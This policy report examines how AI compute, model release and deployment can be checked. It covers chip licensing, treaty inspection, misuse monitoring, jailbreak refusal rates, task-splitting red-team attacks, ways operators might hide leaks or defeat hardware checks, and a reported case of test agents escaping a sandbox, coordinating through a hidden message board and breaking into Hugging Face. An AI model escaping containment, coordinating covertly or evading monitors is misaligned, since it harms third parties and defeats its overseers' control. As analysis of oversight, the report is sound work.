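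The biggest remaining leak is in the answers that the cluster's models send to users. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, and the secure facility has to tolerate some of this variation, which leaves room for a hidden message. In the worst case, where the operator controls every answer, the designers estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes models answer identically every time could largely prevent this leakage, and DeepSeek has already published some.

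The proposal also assumes that the gateway is the only way for data to leave, so someone has to make sure that nobody carries out a disk or installs a hidden transmitter. And the gateway would not stop an operator from using a forbidden model inside the sealed data centre.

### Chips that count and need a licence

A chip could record how much work it has done. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner might be able to falsify the readings.

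Ansari describes a more secure design by the researcher James Petrie, who would spread about 10,000 small security circuits across a chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuit disables part of the chip until a new signed licence arrives. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that circuits this small leave enough room for protection against physical attack.

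A licence that needs renewing is a more reliable off-switch than a remote command to stop. The owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the command, but blocking a licence renewal would only shut the chip down. An expired licence can also slow the chip instead of stopping it. One scheme that Ansari cites would let it run at 1 per cent of its normal speed.

The effect of Representative Foster's planned licensing bill will depend partly on whether licences expire after a certain time or after a certain amount of computation. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s with a 90-day licence could perform 3 × 10^25 operations before the licence expired, three times the EU's threshold. A licence that expired after a set number of operations would stop the chips at whatever total the issuer chose, but it would require a reliable counter.

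In either case, the issuer has to decide whether an owner qualifies for renewal. The licence does not show what the chip has been doing, so the issuer still needs inspections, logs or some other check.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose combining counting, proof and licensing in one device. They would seal each AI chip in a case with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, which would handle all the data and instructions going in and out. If anyone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign its records. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

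The guarantee processors would attach to every intermediate result a signed receipt recording how much computation went into it. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2 × 10^23, 3 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^23 operations to a model. Their processors can add up the receipts and give the inspector a single signed statement that the model took less than 10^24 operations, without revealing the exact total or anything about how the model works.

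Receipts can also help to prove that a data centre did not carry out a secret training run. If the receipts for every job and the recorded idle time together account for the chips' full capacity, none was left over for such a run. This is the strongest answer so far to the problem of the tenth job, at least for chips inside the scheme.

The device can only report, or it can enforce rules. For example, it could stop a training run at a set limit, or require regular tests and stop the run if the model scores too high on a dangerous skill. Enforcement would prevent a breach, whereas a report only helps someone to punish it. But whoever writes the rules could also use them to control what the owner does with its chips.

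Petrie and colleagues recognise that the device cannot detect what a model is for. A model that searches software for weaknesses performs the same calculations whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. A developer could also build one powerful system out of several models that each stay below the limit, and the processors could not easily detect that the models belong together. Petrie and colleagues suggest that regulators look for large numbers of similar training runs and require developers to report what each model is for, which would bring back some of the self-reporting that the hardware was supposed to replace.

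### When the hardware might be ready

Ansari rates the main methods as follows:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspection in person | Deployable now |
| Attestation using existing commercial chips | Near-term |
| Attestation that can withstand a hostile government | Needs research and development |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |
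| Guarantee processors | Needs research and development |
| Licences and off-switches enforced by the chip | Needs research and development |
| Several governments jointly signing off a training run | Speculative |

Commercial chip features fall far short of what an inspector needs. One example is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its own software. An H100 can do this, but according to Ansari the feature does not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and the largest training runs use thousands.

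He cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop metering on the chip, and that it would take another 4 years to become widespread. A programme that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. The second period is hard to shorten because operators have to replace the chips they already own, so a law like the one Foster plans could come into force years before most chips could meet its requirements.

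Some methods might work on existing hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider retrofitted parts and changes to firmware or software as well as new chips. Early versions might use the server's network card as the guarantee processor and protect it with locks, seals and cameras. These early versions would be easier to defeat, so inspectors would have to visit more often.

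### Who would check a treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose putting the United States and China in charge, as the first members of an Executive Council. A technical body would coordinate the checks. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services to check each other's compliance.

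If a country broke the agreement, the others could respond with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt its project. Koopmanschap and Barten point out a simpler measure in the draft treaty, which requires operators to switch off any hardware whose activity inspectors can't verify, and inspectors to keep confirming that it stays off. Checking that a chip is off is far easier than working out what it is computing. The host government could expel the inspectors and switch everything back on, but expelling them would be a clear warning to the other countries.

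*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, relies more on the hardware. Chips would stop automatically at a limit on operations and would not run without a valid licence. Auditors and inspectors would then look for breaches that the hardware had missed, and regulators would seize illegal chips and fine data centres. The proposal takes existing bodies such as the IAEA and the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention as its models. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists repeating declared work among the checks proposed by Scher and colleagues, but not among those proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The scheme from Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore has fewer backup checks if somebody defeats the limit inside the chip.

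Fines and seizures work against a company whose government supports the treaty, but they are much less useful if the government itself is cheating. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, China and the United States would both have seats on the council that governs the agreement. If the technical body accused one of them, any effective response would depend on what the other was willing to do alone.

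The speed of detection would matter more than the formal penalty. Petrie and colleagues used a simple model to estimate when a country would do better to keep such an agreement. They found the agreement stable if early detection limited a cheat's chance of winning the AI race to 75 per cent, an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and victory was worth no more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A rough calculation gives the same limits. If losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing, cheating has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1, the same as keeping the agreement. Slower detection might raise the chance of winning to 90 per cent and the expected value to 1.2, making cheating the better choice.

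### Whether both sides can trust the device

Nearly all these schemes need equipment that the operator cannot corrupt and the checker cannot abuse. An American regulator inspecting an American company can probably accept a device from Nvidia. China would be reluctant to let an American company's chip report on its most valuable AI projects, and the United States would be just as wary of a Chinese device.

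Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design so that each side's experts could examine it. They suggest starting from existing open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. According to Shavit, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had already agreed to use Caliptra. But publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors could take finished chips apart and compare them with the plans, but this destroys the chips, so they could check only a sample. Ilhan and colleagues concluded in a 2026 survey, cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

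Control of the keys matters as much as the design. Nvidia installs each H100's signing key during manufacture, so it could forge the chip's signature if it kept a copy. The company that signs the firmware could also approve a version that skips the logging. Shavit warns that a chipmaker and an operator might collude to do this.

A licensing scheme has to specify which governments must sign each licence. If every government has to sign, each can shut down the others' chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, each can license its own chips and the agreement restrains nobody. A majority vote avoids both problems, but a country that expects to be outvoted may refuse to join. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that an owner could bind its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, with no way to cancel early. Two rivals could do this at the same time without either gaining power over the other's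 chips.

Both sides also have to accept the inspectors. An inspector with enough access to find a hidden modification may also be able to steal a model or install a modification of their own. Scher and colleagues concede that their checks could leak sensitive information. Shavit proposes removing the storage from a server and sending the rest to a neutral site, so that no inspector has to enter the data centre. This would work for inspecting a few dozen chips a month, but it would not provide the continuous access that Scher and colleagues want.

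### Backdoors and broken seals

A country that imports chips has reason to fear that a checking device could contain a backdoor that would let a foreign government copy its data or shut down its chips. If one country controls the licences, it could also withhold them during a trade dispute as easily as after a breach. Ansari doubts that better engineering alone can resolve these concerns.

A device that only reports gives foreign governments much less power than one that also enforces rules. Petrie and colleagues note that a guarantee processor without enforcement rules could not force the owner to do anything. They would also separate the processor from the mechanism that erases its secrets, so that nobody could trigger the erasure remotely. The owner would still have to check that the reports contained nothing secret, which is easier if they consist only of hashes or short signed statements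 that the owner can read.

Ansari would accept a device that a determined government can break, as long as the damage shows. He considers it implausible that even a state laboratory could secretly open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. A hidden change at the design stage or in the factory is more dangerous, because it would affect every chip and leave no broken seal. Tamper-evident cases therefore protect against tampering by a chip's owner but not by its manufacturer, so inspectors would still have to examine the supply chain.

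This approach also makes accidents less costly. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. If 100,000 chips were kept in cases built to destroy their contents, and one case in a thousand went off by mistake each year, the operator would lose 100 chips a year, worth about $3 million. If a seal broke by mistake, the operator would only have to explain what happened.

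Inspectors need a rule for deciding when to stop accepting such explanations. If one seal in a thousand breaks by accident each year, an inspector who examines 750 chips would expect to find fewer than one broken seal. Accidents alone would produce five or more only about once in a thousand years, so a treaty could treat five broken seals as grounds for examining every chip on the site.

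## Conditions on releasing a model and serving it to users

The company that serves a model can read users' requests, so it can often tell whether the model is looking for software flaws on behalf of the software's owner or a thief, which can't be determined from the hardware. Conditions can apply before release, when the company decides who gets access, while people use the model, and when somebody wants to withdraw it.

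| Step | Usual checker | What the checker sees | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The developer, or in China the developer and a regulator | Test results for one version | By serving a different version later |
| Access by identity | The deployer | Documents, payment details, stated purpose | By using somebody else's account |
| Monitoring of use | The deployer's software, then its staff | Requests and answers on its own service | By splitting a task into harmless-looking parts |
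| Withdrawal of access | The deployer, sometimes on a government's orders | Which accounts and versions are active | By keeping a copy of the weights |

### Who approves a release

In China the state takes part in the decision to release a model. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, if its public service could shape opinion or mobilise people. Under technical requirements from 2024, which led to a national standard in November 2025, the company asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The company may run this test itself or hire somebody to do it.

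The Chinese regulator starts from the company's own results, much as the EU's AI Office does with compute estimates, but can keep the service from the public by refusing the filing. The test deals mainly with what a model says, including political content and discrimination, so a model could pass it and still be very good at breaking into computers. The measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

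American developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, then judged them good enough. It had written the threshold, run most of the tests and made the final decision. The delay shows that a company will sometimes follow its own rules even when they hold up its product, but no outsider had to agree that the delay was long enough.

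Companies' risk scales are also hard to compare. On the same day, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) placed Claude Mythos 5.1, its strongest model for cyber work, in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers. The labels don't show whether Astra is much more dangerous or OpenAI's threshold is easier to reach. A government that wanted to attach a legal duty to "critical" models would need its own definition.

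### One model under two names

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to customers Anthropic has vetted. There are separate vetting programmes for defensive cybersecurity and the life sciences. At launch, only some American organisations had access to Mythos, and Anthropic was consulting the US government about admitting more.

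OpenAI similarly restricts access to some functions within a single product, Astra. A small group of "alpha testers" got its full cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Withholding the names may protect the testers from attackers who want to steal their access, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how carefully OpenAI chose them.

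The deployer can check an applicant's documents, employer and professional record, but it has to trust what the applicant says about the purpose of the work. It also may not notice if a vetted employee lends an account to a friend or loses it to a hacker. Conditions on access should therefore cover what happens after approval, for example by requiring a separate login for each person and repeat checks by the deployer.

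Restricted capabilities can also reach customers through other products. Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws and suggests fixes, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan. This may be a sensible compromise, since customers get a narrow tool rather than unrestricted use of the model. But anyone writing a rule to limit "access to the model" would have to specify whether using such a tool counts as access.

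### Screening a billion users

Identity checks are impractical for everyone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, so deployers rely on software to pick out dangerous requests. Suppose a service has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are trying to do serious harm. Its software catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everybody else:

- Abusers flagged: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- Innocent users flagged: 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000
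- Share of flags that are right: 900 ÷ 1,000,900 ≈ 0.09 per cent

Fewer than one flag in a thousand is right. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the work would keep about 50 reviewers busy for a year. Most flags are wrong because abusers are so rare, not because the software is especially bad. Even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more wrong flags than right ones.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of false flags. If it cleared 99 per cent of them and kept 90 per cent of the correct flags, 810 abusers and about 10,000 innocent users would remain flagged, so roughly one flag in 13 would be correct. This works only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. In Anthropic's cyber safeguards, a simple detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic, and a separate language model examines only the conversations the detector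 flags.

Access tiers also make monitoring more practical. With the same error rate, 100,000 vetted customers would produce about 100 false alarms, which one reviewer could check in a day. A deployer that limits its riskiest functions to a group this small could review every alarm.

How a company responds to a flagged request should depend on how likely the flag is to be right. If that chance is one in a thousand, reporting the user to the police would be indefensible, but giving them a weaker answer does little damage. On most of Fable 5.1's interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the cyber requests that the safeguards flag. When Anthropic introduced this fallback with Fable 5 in June, the fallback also applied to certain biology and chemistry requests and attempts to copy the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

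Safeguards still interrupt innocent users, though Anthropic reports that its newest cyber safeguards interrupt users of its coding tool about 60 per cent less often than the previous ones did. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Customers who complain give a deployer a commercial reason to loosen its checks. The victims of an attack that the checks miss may be unable to press for tighter ones, because they may never learn which model the attacker used.

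### What monitoring misses

OpenAI tested whether Astra would refuse forbidden cyber requests when people used jailbreaks, which are tricks to get round its training. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation doesn't estimate Astra's actual weakness, because real attempts are not independent and separate classifiers back up the model's refusals, but it shows why a deployer has to respond to repeated attempts rather than treat each request as new. OpenAI says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk and monitors more of their activity.

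Misuse is harder to prevent when a user splits a task into requests that the policy allows. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. In about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, its testers never got a complete working attack from Fable alone. In ten sessions, though, they got useful pieces by making permitted requests without revealing the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions led to a working attack after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

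Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own, in which case Fable added little. The test still shows a limit that better classifiers won't remove. When a user divides a task between two companies, neither sees the whole task, just as no single operator sees all the chips a customer rents from several. The companies also have no shared register for comparing records.

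Deployers also keep those records for a limited time. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google keeps them for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Some customers can have their content excluded from the logs. An investigator who learns of an attack four months later may find no record of it.

In June 2026 Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 to study jailbreaks, even though this hurt its customer relations. By September eligible business customers could use Fable 5.1 with no retention, pending a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under that system, customers store the data on infrastructure they control, and by default their own staff do any human review. A bank worried about a rogue employee would probably review its alarms carefully, but a company misusing the model would be reviewing its own misconduct.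 The system's value against such a company therefore depends on the automated checks and what they report to Anthropic.

### Thousands of accounts, one customer

Deployers have a stronger motive to investigate when they are the victims. Rivals can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Collecting enough answers takes far more access than one account allows. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

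That comes to fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which shared payment methods and internet addresses, sent similar requests and were active at coordinated times. In some cases, it says, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their services. Outsiders cannot check the accusation without the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with the three companies it accuses. Still, comparing accounts is the right way to detect this kind of evasion.

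Seven months later Anthropic still described distillation as often happening on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts. It responded partly by preventing new accounts on its developer interface from editing earlier parts of a conversation while preserving the record of Claude's reasoning, which had been a publicly known way to extract that reasoning. Existing accounts kept the ability, so anyone who had opened fraudulent accounts before September could go on using them this way until a later model removed it.

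These cases show that deployers can find coordinated accounts when they try, but not that they try as hard when the harm falls on somebody else. A regulator could ask a company to run the same comparisons for users who seem to be preparing attacks or evading a ban. It could then open linked accounts without warning to test whether the company finds them.

### Withdrawing access

A deployer can slow, suspend or close an account, and can retire a whole model. Governments have also begun to use this power. The EU can order restrictions on a model already on its market, and in June 2026 the United States used an export-control directive.

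According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a US government order it received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. GovCon Wire reports that the company explained it couldn't reliably verify users' nationality in real time.

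The condition depended on users' citizenship, which the checker did not know. Deployers usually know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality controls. Such controls would mean collecting passports from a very large number of people, and a citizen could still type in questions for a foreigner.

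A complete shutdown, by contrast, is easy to verify, because anyone with an account can try to use the model. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July. The government had lifted the directive after negotiations in which Anthropic made four commitments, including early access for government testers.

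The dispute also shows why the evidence for a withdrawal matters. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could do the same, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody else could judge who was right without a published finding. A statute that allows emergency withdrawal could require the government to show its evidence to a court or an independent technical panel within a few days.

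### Confirming which model is being served

Even a very thorough test before release is of little use if the company later serves something else. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so proof that a server was running the right weights would not show which set of safeguards was in place. When Fable passes a flagged request to Opus 4.8, the user gets an answer from a different model. TechSpot described that handover in Fable 5 as silent. A condition therefore has to cover the weights, the safeguards and the rules for passing requests to other models.

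The more rigorous way to confirm that users are served the tested model is attestation, in which a sealed-off part of the processor runs the model and signs a statement identifying it. An outsider compares that statement with a fingerprint of the version the testers examined. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support this, and Google offers it for general cloud computing, but Ansari found in 2026 that none of the four large providers he studied offered it to customers who use a model through its standard interface. He expects they could do so within two or three years. *Laminator*, a 2025 research design he cites, also certifies which model and question produced each answer, but no provider has deployed such certificates.

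A company can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the weights. Researchers have done this for small models. For the largest models, Ansari reports that the proof adds orders of magnitude too much time and computing power to be commercially practical.

Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning. The signatures let each company check that reasoning sent back by a customer came from its own model and has not been altered. Outsiders cannot use them to confirm which model produced the reasoning, so a regulator should not accept them as proof of that.

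Test queries can check which model a deployer is serving without the deployer's cooperation. A tester puts the same set of questions to the approved model and, through an ordinary account, to the deployed one. Because a model can answer the same question in several ways, the tester has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2025) for 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published. The companies may not have meant to deceive anyone, since providers often compress a model to save money, and this changes its answers.

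That study could use published weights for comparison. With a closed model, only someone who had access before release has reliable answers to compare against, so a law that requires testing should let testers keep the answers they collect. A dishonest deployer might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the approved model. Testers can make this harder by using new questions and unconnected accounts, and by testing at irregular times.

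By sending requests to a model, a tester can check its safeguards more easily than its weights. If the approved version blocks a certain kind of request, the tester can send one and see whether it is still blocked. But companies adjust their safeguards often, sometimes for good reasons. Fable 5.1, for example, allows users to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 restricted more heavily. A rule has to specify which changes the company may make freely and which require a new assessment, or almost every update will look like a breach.

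### When the deployer is the adversary

Ansari's September paper examines 20 mechanisms that work while a model is in use, distinct from the 20 hardware mechanisms in his April paper. Six monitor, seven verify and seven enforce. He rated how ready each one was, using research papers and documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of 22 May 2026. When unsure between two ratings, he chose the more cautious one. Fifteen of the 20 have a basis in commercial tools already in use, including usage records, account checks, output filters and rate limits.

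Ansari acknowledges that "in use" is a low bar. For example, reports of capability tests count as ready, although they depend on the developer's honesty. He therefore also asked how well each mechanism would hold against 12 kinds of adversary: developers, deployers, users and people who modify models, each with low, medium or high capability.

Thirteen mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a highly capable one. Against a highly capable deployer, such as a government that runs its own servers, none was adequate, three were partly effective and 17 were inadequate. This is because most of the mechanisms are features of the deployer's own service, and a deployer that wants to cheat can turn them off. The mechanisms that work best against such a deployer rely on cryptographic keys it does not control, though a government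 might be able to steal the keys.

Ansari had a second person repeat seven of his 20 readiness ratings. The two agreed on five and were one step apart on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven ratings are too few for either figure to mean much. The check also covered only readiness, so the finding about government deployers is Ansari's judgment alone. That finding is still believable because it depends mostly on who controls the servers and hardly at all on fine distinctions between ratings.

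### Open weights

Once a developer publishes its model's weights, the deployer can no longer check users' compliance. People can run the model on their own machines, where nobody asks for identification, reads the requests or keeps a log. The developer also can't withdraw the model, because it can't delete other people's copies.

Users can also change the model. Ansari cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that further training can remove a model's safety behaviour. Filters that run outside the model still work after such training, but only where somebody chooses to run them. A cloud provider's rental records are also little help, because one copy of a model needs so few chips. Ansari concludes that the remaining option is controlling the hardware. That could restrict large services built on open models, but it would hardly restrict somebody with one powerful computer.

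Restrictions on closed models therefore work only until an open model can do the same things. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That estimate is more than a year old and covers general ability, so the gap in cybersecurity could be quite different. If it were also three months, limiting Astra's full cyber functions to selected testers would give defenders about that long to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Even that short delay would be useful, because repaired flaws stay repaired. But keeping a capability out of reach for longer would also require imposing conditions on developers of open models before they publish.

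## Checking what developers say about themselves

Most conditions on AI models are based on what the developer reports about itself, such as how much compute it used or how a model performed in tests. These reports may be wrong because the developer is lying or because it hasn't noticed what its own models are doing. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 show how much developers notice.

### Two weeks of warning

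In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. It ran them as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, inside a sandbox meant to cut them off from the internet. Some got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. Around this time an internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
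| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of a shared server. They take it offline and start fixing the faults |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
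| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, tells Hugging Face and begins to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack, but the people who responded let the test continue. Eight days later they found a much more serious breach, and the tests were running again within two days. OpenAI writes that the managers responsible for incidents did not know at the time that agents had built a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

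OpenAI also needed help from the victim, Hugging Face, to work out what had happened. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already detected the break-in itself and replaced two of those credentials. If Hugging Face had been less watchful, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect the alert to the break-in.

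OpenAI told the public a day after the discovery, so the delay was in noticing. In another case, both noticing and reporting were slow. An OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government found out on 10 September, 84 days after the event and at least ten days after OpenAI knew.

### Investigators who came by invitation

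OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They spoke to nine researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report. The two sides agreed to leave out the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

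To check whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. If OpenAI had held back many transcripts, the investigators would have found messages whose authors were missing from the transcripts they had. The check would be stronger if the two records came from different companies, but OpenAI would still have had to alter both consistently to hide missing transcripts.

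Wider access also changed the investigators' findings. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had, and the investigators substantially revised their report. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

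The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but admit that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

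They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before it came out. The account of the missed warnings therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's word. The company deserves some credit for publishing dates that make it look bad, but outsiders can't tell whether it left out other damaging dates.

A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong called for investigators to have the same access and independence as America's National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. If companies refused, the reader wanted laws to compel them after serious incidents. Air-crash investigators don't need the airline's permission, so they needn't worry about being invited back. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants companies to log such incidents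 systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

### When the tester loses control

Having someone else run the tests doesn't remove the danger. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed incidents involving misconfigured evaluations, and Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports an October speech by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, about developers and independent evaluators that had lost control of their agents. Wijk and colleagues also cite an incident report from Britain's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing, which suggests that government testers have the same problem.

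A tester has to switch off a model's safeguards, as OpenAI did in July, to measure the most it can do. An outside tester who did this would have the model in its most dangerous form, possibly with a smaller security team than the developer's.

A law that requires outside tests should therefore hold the tester to the same isolation standard as the developer. It should also specify which of them must warn the victim if an agent escapes. Otherwise each may wait for the other to do it, because the news will embarrass both.

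### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Office can investigate without an invitation. It gained this power on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can:

- demand information and documents;
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it;
- order a company to correct a breach or reduce a risk;
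- impose fines, which for a large company can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

The EU AI Office has a small staff for such strong powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it has 145 employees, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the 72 now in the two teams.

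The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* as 29 August. The office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the 72 people divided their time evenly among 30 companies, each company would get fewer than three. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the office should instead concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

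A request for information still relies on the company's own account, but according to Mondaq, each request must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the summer's incidents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Nearly five months after the attack, a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission, the checker with the strongest powers, had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

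The Commission may also have something to lose by finding a breach. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg warns that the investigations could increase tensions. An official who finds a serious breach would therefore need support from politicians who also have to consider trade.

### An auditor that the developer hires

Illinois relies on private auditors to check developers' compliance. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its strictest duties, like those in California's 2025 law, apply to developers that use more than 10^26 operations in training and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028 these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and hire an auditor every year to check that they have done so.

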